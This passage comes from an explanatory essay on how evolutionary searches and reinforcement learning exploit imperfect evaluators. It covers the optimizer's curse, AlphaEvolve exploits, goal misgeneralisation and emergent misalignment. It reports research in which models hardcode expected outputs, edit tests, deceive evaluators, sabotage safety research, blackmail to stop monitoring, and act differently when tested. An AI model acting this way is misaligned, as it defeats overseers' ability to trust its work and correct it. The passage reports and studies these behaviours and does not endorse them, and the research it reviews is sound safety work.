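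Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much the extra tests help in reinforcement learning. He trained copies of a small language model on the same 250 exercises, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra ones. The original tests rewarded 2,821 answers that the extra tests rejected, and Zhang confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. They inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Yet on held-out exercises, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher.

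This result was better than one might have feared. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies training with randomly flipped test results, but notes that its controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots, which Zhang tested. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out. Still, Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights and trained for 400 steps, and he makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The result is also less reassuring for evolution, because a trained model goes on to write other programs, whereas the user of an evolutionary search gets the program that passed, with any bugs the tests missed.

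Extra tests can themselves be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, the correct solution failed 65 of the 105. One was written as if a function for encoding web text decoded it. A second language model had read the tests and approved many faulty ones like this. Rajan repaired 9 of 11 tasks by running each new test on the correct solution first and asking for another when it failed.

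Random cases are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Counterexample-guided synthesis, a method from research on automatic programming, searches for them directly. One program proposes a candidate that passes all the current tests. A second program, the verifier, searches for an input on which the candidate violates a specification. If it finds one, that input is added to the tests and the loop repeats. In the sorting example, the verifier might return 5 4 3 2 1, which would eliminate the three-pass program.

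A few well-chosen tests can be enough to identify the correct function. With the parity functions of 20 inputs, a proposer that always picks a function fitting the tests so far needs at most 20 counterexamples, because each one rules out exactly half of the remaining functions.

The final guarantee is that the verifier found no more counterexamples, so it is only as good as the verifier's search. For small problems the verifier can check every input, and for some larger ones it can prove that no counterexample exists. Zhong and colleagues use a looser version of this method to strengthen benchmarks, with one AI system looking for ways to cheat and another repairing the checks. If the first system finds no way to cheat, a better one still might.

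Tests can evolve as well. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are out of order. Hillis wanted a network that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best one known had 60. His ordinary evolutionary search got stuck at 65. He then evolved a second population of small sets of test cases, where each set scored well if networks failed to sort its cases. With both populations evolving, the search reached 61.

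Evolving the tests kept them difficult. Once most networks could sort a given list, that list no longer helped distinguish better networks from worse ones, and harder lists replaced it. Each network also had to be tested on only a few lists at a time. The drawback is that the tests adapt to the weaknesses of the current networks, so a case that every network can handle may disappear from the tests, and a later network may then fail on it without anybody noticing.

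### When a finite set of tests is complete

For sorting networks, though, a final check can prove that the solution is correct. According to the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers. Checking a 16-input network this way takes 2^16, or 65,536, tests, while checking every order of 16 different numbers would take about 21 trillion.

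To prove this, suppose a network fails on some list of numbers, so that a larger number, say 9, comes out ahead of a smaller one, say 4. Replace every number in the list that is 9 or more with a 1, and every smaller number with a 0. Each comparison puts the replacements in the same order as the original numbers, apart from ties, which make no difference. The replacements therefore take the same route through the network, and a 1 comes out ahead of a 0. So any network that fails on some list of numbers also fails on some list of zeros and ones.

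The tester has to run all but 17 of these lists. Those 17 are already in order, and a network that always puts the smaller number first never disturbs them. For each of the other 65,519, some network fails on that list but sorts every other list of zeros and ones. If she drew 300 of the 65,536 lists at random, such a network would have a 99.5% chance of passing.

The principle works because a sorting network can do nothing except compare and swap. An ordinary program can contain an instruction to return the wrong answer for one particular list of 16 numbers and still sort every list of zeros and ones. Testing an ordinary program completely is possible only when it has few possible inputs. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38. A designer who wants the guarantee for sorting has to restrict the search to networks,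 each of which sorts lists of one fixed length.

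## How selection finds the errors in a fitness function

Complete tests like those for sorting networks are rare, so most fitness functions overrate some candidates and underrate others. These errors would do little harm if a designer scored one candidate picked at random. But a search scores thousands of candidates and keeps the highest scorers, and a candidate can score high because it is good or because the fitness function overrates it.

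### True value plus error

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with a true value of 2 is then better than about 98% of the others.

The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is 3.24 on average. Each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 candidates therefore scores 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, on average. True value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score, and the winner's true value is only about 2.3.

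| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The more candidates there are, the more the score overstates the winner's value, from 1.1 points up to 3.4. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The winner still gets better, though, so a designer who only wants an improvement can tolerate the overstatement. It's a bigger problem for one who wants to know whether the winner is good enough to use.

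Larger errors make both problems worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the score is true value. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 10.3 and has a true value of about 1.

### When a few errors are very large

The winner keeps improving in this model because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. An error of 6 is far less likely than an error of 3, so a very high score usually reflects some true value as well as error.

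Suppose instead that the largest errors follow a power law, so that one candidate in 1,000 is overrated by more than 10 points and one in a million by more than 100. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates now has an average true value of about 0.4, and the highest-scoring of a million about 0.04, which is hardly better than a candidate picked at random. An error of 100 points is almost as likely as one of 98, so a candidate can reach a score of 100 without being any good.

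Kwa and two colleagues proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), about language models trained with a learned reward function. If the function's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are fairly common, some models can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they were trained from. The reward functions they examined seemed to have light tails, so the result describes a possible risk rather than how those systems behave.

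Programs are a worrying case because exploiting a single bug in the evaluator can raise the score more than any real improvement, as it did for the scheduler that placed 3 of 300 transactions. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug worth 20 points, and the score is otherwise exact. The chance that at least one candidate exploits the bug rises from 10% in a search of 100 candidates to 63% in a search of 1,000, and the winner's average true value falls from 2.3 to 1.4. A short trial run could therefore easily make this evaluator look sound.

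### The measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes with optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these as proxies to optimize a language model's answers. The proxy reward kept rising, while the reward from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell.

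In one method, they sampled n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest. They measured the strength of this selection by d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) and found that the true reward closely followed the formula d(α − βd). Here α is how fast the reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For example, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and falls back to zero when n is about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning they used a similar formula, d(α − β ln d).

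In the normal model, the winner's true value grows roughly in proportion to d, so β is about zero. The measured fall means that the proxies' errors were worse than independent bell-curve noise. Larger proxies and those with more training data did better.

The models were small by today's standards, the "true" reward came from another model, and there was no inheritance between answers. But the experiment does show why a designer shouldn't wait for the score to fall before stopping a search. The peak in "true" reward didn't show up in the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues could see it only because they had a second measurement.

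### Errors that candidates inherit

Some errors are random noise, as when a program's running time depends on what else the computer is doing. In the first example, if the designer rescores the best of 1,000 candidates, its score will drop from 4.6 to about 2.3. A search that stores only the first measurement keeps this lucky candidate as a parent and compares later candidates with a score they are unlikely to reach. Google DeepMind researchers who used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, found that the search was selecting for measurement noise.

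Repeating the measurement helps. If the designer uses her 1,000 evaluations to score 250 candidates four times each, the winner's true value rises from 2.3 to about 2.5, even though she tries only a quarter as many candidates.

Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the error comes from a flaw in the evaluator. Rescoring the winner gives 4.6 again, and its offspring can inherit the code that exploits the flaw.

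The Price equation, a formula from biology, gives how fast selection spreads a trait. Harris (2026) derives it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* for a population in which a candidate's fitness determines its number of offspring. The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness, plus the average change that mutation makes in the trait.

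Suppose fitness is true value plus an inherited error, the two are independent, and mutation changes neither on average. If average fitness is 10, the variance of true value is 4 and the variance of the error is 1, one generation raises average true value by 0.4 and average error by 0.1. Once selection has reduced the variance of true value to, say, 0.25, with the error's still at 1, the next generation adds only about 0.025 to average true value but still adds about 0.1 to average error. A long search can therefore go from mostly finding better candidates to mostly finding overrated ones. Exploits can also appear early, as AdaEvolve's did on transaction scheduling.

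### AI systems that design their successors

Harris's main subject is a future in which AI systems write their own successors. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system could write a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as a tree that branches without end. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. People can't change these probabilities, but they do control fitness, which is how much computing they give to each program's descendants.

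In this model, fitness can fall all the way to zero if every program can write only one successor and each successor is worse than the last, because selection never has two programs to choose between. A program's long-run success depends on how its whole line of descendants grows, so a high scorer that writes poor successors eventually dies out.

Harris proves that fitness rises to its maximum under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program's chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself, must be at least some fixed amount above zero. Locked copies keep a good program in the population even if its other successors are worse. The fittest locked lines then outgrow the rest. If two lines start at the same size, and one grows by 10% each generation while the other doesn't grow, the first is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100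 generations.

Harris then considers programs whose usefulness to people is only partly predictable from their fitness. If the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness changes continuously with fitness, then under the same two conditions, expected usefulness converges to the average for programs at the maximum fitness.

But that average may be low. If the fittest programs are less useful than those slightly below them, evolution will still end up with the fittest. The theorem also fails if the possible harm is unlimited. If a single program of zero fitness would be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of one can make the expected outcome arbitrarily bad, even when nearly all programs are close to maximum fitness. And if fitness has no upper limit, a large share of unfit programs can keep reappearing.

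Another of Harris's results is about deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under the two conditions, both contributions converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, a program can reach the highest possible fitness of 13 only if both contributions are at their maximum. Deception spreads because programs with higher fitness reproduce more, even if no program intends to deceive.

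The result holds even if deception can contribute only a tenth of a point, though the proof doesn't show how many generations this would take. It depends heavily on the traits being independent. In practice, a program that puts effort into deception may have less left for its task, or evaluators may punish the deception they catch. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of code, and the ways programs and people adjust to each other. I would read the theorem as describing what selection does when deception is rewarded and nothing opposes it.

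Harris suggests basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This could remove the selection pressure to deceive people, but he accepts that it wouldn't end reward hacking. The proof applies to any second contribution to the score, whether it comes from fooling a person or exploiting a bug in an automatic test.

### Exploits in automatic evaluators

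Searches also exploit the evaluators used in mathematics, which are some of the most objective. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve some problems with a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. Their evaluators approximated such conditions by checking a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found candidates that met the condition at those points but not between them. For instance, the function cos(2000πx) would pass a check at every multiple of 1/1000, where it equals 1, but it drops to −1 halfway between them.

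A problem about integrals went wrong in a similar way. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, for every shift between 0 and 1. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411, so the false score was easy to recognize, but most problems have no known limit of this kind.

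Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions with fixed-width steps if they tried the problem again. The integrals of such functions are finite sums, so the evaluator can calculate them without sampling. AlphaEvolve had improved the published bounds on several related problems with the same restriction.

An unexpected score can also be a real discovery rather than a bug. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers made a certain inequality true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this by searching for polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs. It couldn't rule out some of them. When they inspected its polynomials, they realized that they had overlooked a consequence of their condition that the roots add up to zero. From this they conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

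Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but the candidate program supplies the object that the function examines. If the score depends on a list's length, and the candidate's code determines what value is returned for that length, the candidate can in effect set its own score. A programmer who thinks of this can prevent it by copying the result into an ordinary list before measuring it.

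Making a score more informative can add errors of this kind. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score gave no credit for coming close. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team considered partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but the participant warned that a 99% solution may look nothing like a complete one. They discussed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

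### Two missing rules in a memory experiment

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need for long texts. A language model's key-value cache stores data about every token the model has processed, and for a long prompt it can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens' data to discard. Each candidate policy's score depended on how well a model did on long-text tasks after the policy had shrunk the cache.

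In one run, a mutation deleted the short piece of code that cut the token list to the permitted length. The policy then kept the entire cache and scored very well, because a model answers better with its full cache than with most of it removed. The evaluator for transaction scheduling had a similar gap.

Poudel and colleagues added a rule that a policy choosing single tokens must return exactly the permitted number of them, with no repeats. Policies that keep or drop whole chunks have a slightly looser rule. The evaluator treats a violation as invalid output rather than giving it a low score. If violations had only incurred a penalty, a policy that cheated could still have outscored those that followed the rule by gaining enough elsewhere.

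They also found a weakness in OpenEvolve. As in AlphaEvolve, the user marks the parts of the program that may change, but OpenEvolve's code for applying edits didn't enforce the marks. In a run of 1,500 rounds, a program at round 1,073 came within about half a point of the policy they eventually published. Edits to code outside the marked parts then allowed another line of programs to displace it.

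They propose rejecting any edit that falls outside the marks, telling the language model that such edits will be discarded, and having the evaluator check for policies that return everything. The first change takes about ten lines of code. None of these changes requires a better measure of memory use or accuracy. The evaluator had no rule about how many tokens a policy could return, and OpenEvolve had no way to enforce the marks.

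### Older cases

Such exploits are much older than language models. In 2018 Lehman, Clune and many colleagues collected researchers' stories of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the fitness function checked whether the output was in order. GenProg found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the check because it had no items out of order.

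Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to stop the plane without too much force. The search produced controllers that applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and registered as zero, so they got perfect scores even though they would have killed the pilot.

Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The programs evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs, and then copied quickly in the main population. After Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, some programs evolved to copy quickly only part of the time, at random, which let them pass the test by chance.

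These are anecdotes, and researchers are more likely to remember and tell the strange ones, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. It does show that random edits and selection are enough to produce exploits, without a language model or any understanding of the evaluator.

### Looking for exploits before and during a run

A designer can look for loopholes before the search starts. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes a critique agent, a language model that reads the experiment's setup and looks for patterns that have led to exploits before. They found it effective against common exploits, but new ones still often emerged during the runs. They didn't compare similar experiments with and without the agent, so the study doesn't show how many exploits it prevented. The agent is still worth using, since a full run can take days and thousands of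 calls to a language model.

Participants found many of the remaining exploits by watching the search. They did short runs first, looked at the results, corrected the setup and ran the search again. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Participants rarely read the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long, and looked mainly at the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of them. Checking the output this way works well for an arrangement of spheres, but less well for a program whose faults show only on unusual inputs.

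Each correction removes one error and leaves the rest. In the earlier example, a designer may fix the bug that one candidate in 1,000 exploits but leave another that only one in 100,000 exploits. The repaired evaluator will look reliable in a search of 1,000 candidates, but a search of a million will probably find the second bug. Designers should therefore check the evaluator again when they increase the size of a search, even if it has worked well until then.

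### Held-out tests and judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting exploits afterwards. The study gave AI coding agents programming problems they could easily cheat on by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test file. It then looked for cheating with held-out tests, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test file, and compared the results with human review. The judge was very good at catching clear cases, and held-out tests added little.

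This is consistent with the statistical case for held-out tests. A held-out test shows that a program fails on new cases, whether the cause is cheating or an honest mistake. A judge who reads the code can see a table of stored answers. The designer needs the held-out test to estimate how often the program will fail, while the judge helps her find out what is wrong with the evaluator.

It also matters when she uses the judge. Suppose it misses 5% of exploits. If she uses it only on the final winner, and that winner is an exploit, the judge has a 95% chance of catching it. If she uses it to screen every candidate during the search, and the search produces 1,000 different exploits, about 50 will get through. Selection can then build on those 50, so the winner may well be an exploit that the judge misses. Georgiev and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap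 language models, among other weaknesses. A designer can screen candidates with one judge and check the final winner with a different one.

### When an imperfect evaluator is good enough

An imperfect evaluator can still guide a search or a training run. Suppose it passes a random 10% of bad answers and fails a random 10% of good ones. A system that answers correctly with probability p then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. One that is right 60% of the time passes 58% of its tests, and one that is right 50% of the time passes 50%. The better system still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 8, so telling the two apart takes about one and a half times as many tests.

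If the evaluator wrongly passes a fraction a of bad answers and wrongly fails a fraction b of good ones, the pass rate is a + (1 − a − b)p, where p is the fraction of answers that are good. The pass rate rises with p as long as a + b is less than 1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* examines errors of this kind by randomly flipping test results during training.

The argument fails when candidates can affect the error rate. If a program redefines the length of a list, the evaluator wrongly passes it every time, so a is 100% for that program. It then beats any legitimate program that sometimes fails. Random errors slow a search, but selection can favor errors that a candidate can cause and pass on.

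An imperfect evaluator can still be useful for such problems if it is fast and the designer checks the results with a better one. In one set of experiments, Georgiev and colleagues measured polynomials on a coarse set of points during the search and checked the finished ones on a finer set. In another, they compared a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. The highest scorers may all share one fault, like the cleaning robots that sweep dirt under the rug, so the designer should run some of the slower checks during the search.

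## Why systems that pass the tests can fail on hard cases

Even if an evaluator grades every test case correctly, the candidate with the best score can fail on untested cases. The score depends only on what the candidate does in the tested cases, and many different internal rules produce the same behaviour in those cases but different behaviour elsewhere.

### Many rules with the same score

A program that answers yes or no based on four yes-or-no facts has 16 possible cases to handle, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules for answering them. A candidate that passes tests on 12 of the cases may be following any of 16 rules, all of which agree on those 12. On each of the four untested cases, eight of these rules give yes and eight give no, so the tests alone are no evidence about the untested cases. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on the same kind of counting.

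Programs usually do better than this because a search doesn't choose among the rules at random. It is more likely to produce short rules, rules a few edits away from the starting program, or rules that were common in its language model's training data. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. It helps when a language model proposes a standard sorting method, because that method works on lists of any length.

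If the search's bias doesn't suit the problem, the score won't correct it. Suppose two rules pass every test, and one new candidate in 100 follows rule A while one in 10,000 follows rule B. The search will find A before B about 99% of the time, whichever one the designer wanted. She needs a test case on which A and B disagree. Unless she has a specification to check candidates against, she has to think of the wrong rule before she can write that case.

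### Smiling faces and camouflaged tanks

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make powerful AI systems care about people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, and explained why in *Magical Categories* (2008).

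His example has 11 training pictures. Three show smiles and count as positive, while the others show frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all 11 pictures, and so does a rule that accepts anything shaped like a smile. The two rules would classify a smiley face made of molecules differently, but the training pictures don't include one. Each new labelled picture rules out half the rules still possible, but an enormous number remain. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each can be positive or negative. Labelled pictures alone could therefore single out one rule only if they included every possible image.

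Yudkowsky also tells a story that he admits may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all of another 100 photos held out for testing. In the army's own trials it did no better than chance. The tank photos were from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-out photos had the same flaw as the training photos, so they couldn't reveal it.

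In the mailing-list message *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face scenario inconsistent because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human being. He thought the tank network simply lacked intelligence. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner would classify things as people do if its reward for learning classifications depended on agreeing with them. By then he had also given up the idea of fixing the classifications in advance and wanted the machine to keep learning them.

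Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a smile. But telling them apart doesn't settle which should count as positive. Someone who wanted a network to recognise cloudy days might have trained it on the same photos and got one that recognises tanks.

Large language models have since borne out part of Hibbard's prediction, that a capable learner can know the human classification. They learn human concepts from human text, and a good one can explain why nobody wants a galaxy full of smiley faces. But a model that knows what people want doesn't always act on it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on some of its tasks. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour was what the user had intended, it answered no ten times out of ten. Hibbard's argument also depends on the reward making the learner use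 the human classification in cases where nobody checks.

*Magical Categories* raises a further problem, which would remain even if the machine recognised exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work. A more powerful version could force people's faces into permanent smiles, an option that no test of the weak version would include.

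Some cases also raise questions that nobody has yet considered. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece contain no information about whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is killing, because the people labelling them would never have faced the question. Hibbard's later proposal partly deals with this because a machine that keeps learning could ask people about a new case, provided it first recognised that the case was new.

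### What human evolution shows

People who disagree about this problem often argue over human evolution, the one search known to have produced general intelligence. Biologists measure its results by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and the relatives it helps.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky observes that before the 20th century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. People wanted food, sex and much else, and in ancestral conditions these desires led to offspring. For most of human history, a desire for sex could raise fitness almost as well as a desire to reproduce, so there was little selection pressure to replace one with the other. People now use contraception without any instinctive revulsion.

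Nate Soares applied this to AI in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects AI systems to start working well in areas far outside their training, a change he calls the sharp left turn, and he thinks their alignment with human goals will predictably fail to carry over. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* he separates two claims that people often conflate. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The second, which he accepts is more debatable, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness.

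One reply is that natural selection never favoured a single trait. It favoured dark moths in sooty English cities and pale moths once the air was cleaner, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each. In people it favoured the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and most people still have all three. Modern contraception isn't a sharp break from the past either, because foragers limited their families by other means, including infanticide. If people still want what selection made them want, an AI system trained steadily towards one goal might keep that goal even more reliably.

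This is a good answer to the claim that a system's behaviour will become unrecognisable outside its training conditions. It doesn't answer the more modest claim that a system can keep exactly the drives it was selected for while those drives start to produce different results. For example, people still desire sex, but that desire leads to fewer children than it used to.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing human evolution with AI training. The genes of people today built brains that learned from scratch in the modern world, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, at two per second, while evolution makes one. The reward system that guides this learning includes nothing about genetic fitness. An ancient forager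 and a modern office worker are therefore products of separate training runs on different data, whereas a developer trains a model and then uses that same model.

For ordinary AI training, this objection seems right. It means that we can't use contraception to predict how badly a trained model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that the model will behave well. The objection is weaker when developers evolve systems that learn for themselves, as Clune proposed. The outer search would score results while each candidate formed its own goals, and Pope blames this two-level arrangement for the human case. However, he adds that no sane developer would follow evolution in giving the inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer search.

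*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* offers a third view, that humans are a success. Measured by number of gene copies, humanity has done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, but nobody has found any.

A commenter replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone has fewer offspring as the gene spreads, eventually half as many as they otherwise would. The gene will still take over, and the average number of offspring will fall to 55% of its original level. A large population therefore doesn't show that people pursue what selection favoured.

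Even by its own measure, the post shows only that humanity has scored well so far. As the post acknowledges, a species that had died out couldn't be having this discussion. A system whose drives differ from what its score measures can still score very well for a long time, which is the situation that worries Soares.

A review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. Supervision matters because people can correct a wrong rule when it first causes trouble, if they notice in time. Researchers can test directly how often trained systems learn such rules, but they can't settle the question by looking at human evolution.

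### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In an early experiment in 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained small agents on CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran skilfully to the right, but often passed the coin without collecting it. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level.

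Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward function had no error, since every rewarded agent had reached the coin. Pope's objection doesn't apply here either, because the agents had finished learning before the coin moved.

In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, even though the agent received a penalty each time.

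A designer who has noticed that the coin in CoinRun always appears in the same place during training can deal with the problem by varying its position. But a large language model's training contains far too many such coincidences for anyone to list.

### Whether reward hacking spreads

A language model that learns to cheat on programming tests may have learned something narrow, such as "end the program before the tests run", or something broad, such as "get the reward, regardless of what people want". Either would earn full reward, so researchers have to look at the model's behaviour outside the programming tasks to tell which it learned.

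Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow training can have broad effects, which they called emergent misalignment. After they trained models to imitate insecure code, the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The models learned to write insecure code by copying examples, though, rather than discovering it through reward.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic coding tasks that were vulnerable to those methods. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its makers' goals and sabotaged safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. In one test it tried to sabotage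 the research code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct continued when it worked on tasks as an agent.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models with 7 to 120 billion weights (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models cheated consistently, but the other misconduct varied between models and runs. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that reinforcement learning alone produced cheating without serious misconduct elsewhere.

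Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect. They changed the test cases for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail. The model they trained, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, could get the reward only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into its program, and the prompt hinted at how to do this. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

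To measure misconduct, Jose and Stastny had a Claude model act out 101 scenarios with each trained model and grade eight kinds of bad behaviour. They added two staged temptations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that monitors AI models. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking trading rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI more influence. The combined misconduct score rose at about the point where a model began to cheat, and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

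They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable here. This method is called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. Models trained with and without the line learned the same behavior and earned the same reward, but the line changed how they behaved elsewhere. A search that selected by reward would not have favored either group.

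Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. This seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended the view in debates and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after the reinforcement learning, its misconduct was worse than without the documents. Misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest together, so chance alone would produce this result less than 1% of the time.

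Some of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to interfere with monitoring. But the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left out the monitoring test. They suspect that the model had already learned to link cheating with other misconduct from its original training text, and that the documents couldn't override this link. When they used documents to create a new link between cheating and a preference for judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat began to reason that way more often.

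This result comes from one model and one set of tasks, so it can't explain why the British team found weaker effects and no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. But it does show that a model can pass direct questions, debates and related tasks about a belief and still respond to later training as if it didn't hold that belief. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns of a similar problem with common remedies for emergent misalignment. They can leave misconduct that appears only when the context contains a trigger, so a test without the trigger would miss it.

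The risk that cheating will spread to other behaviour arises when a candidate is itself a general model, as in Harris's theory of AI systems that design their successors. It doesn't arise for an evolved sorting program, which has no other behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

Some systems behave differently because they are in a test. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. A language model can also behave differently in a test, even without selection for doing so, because it can detect that the scenario looks artificial.

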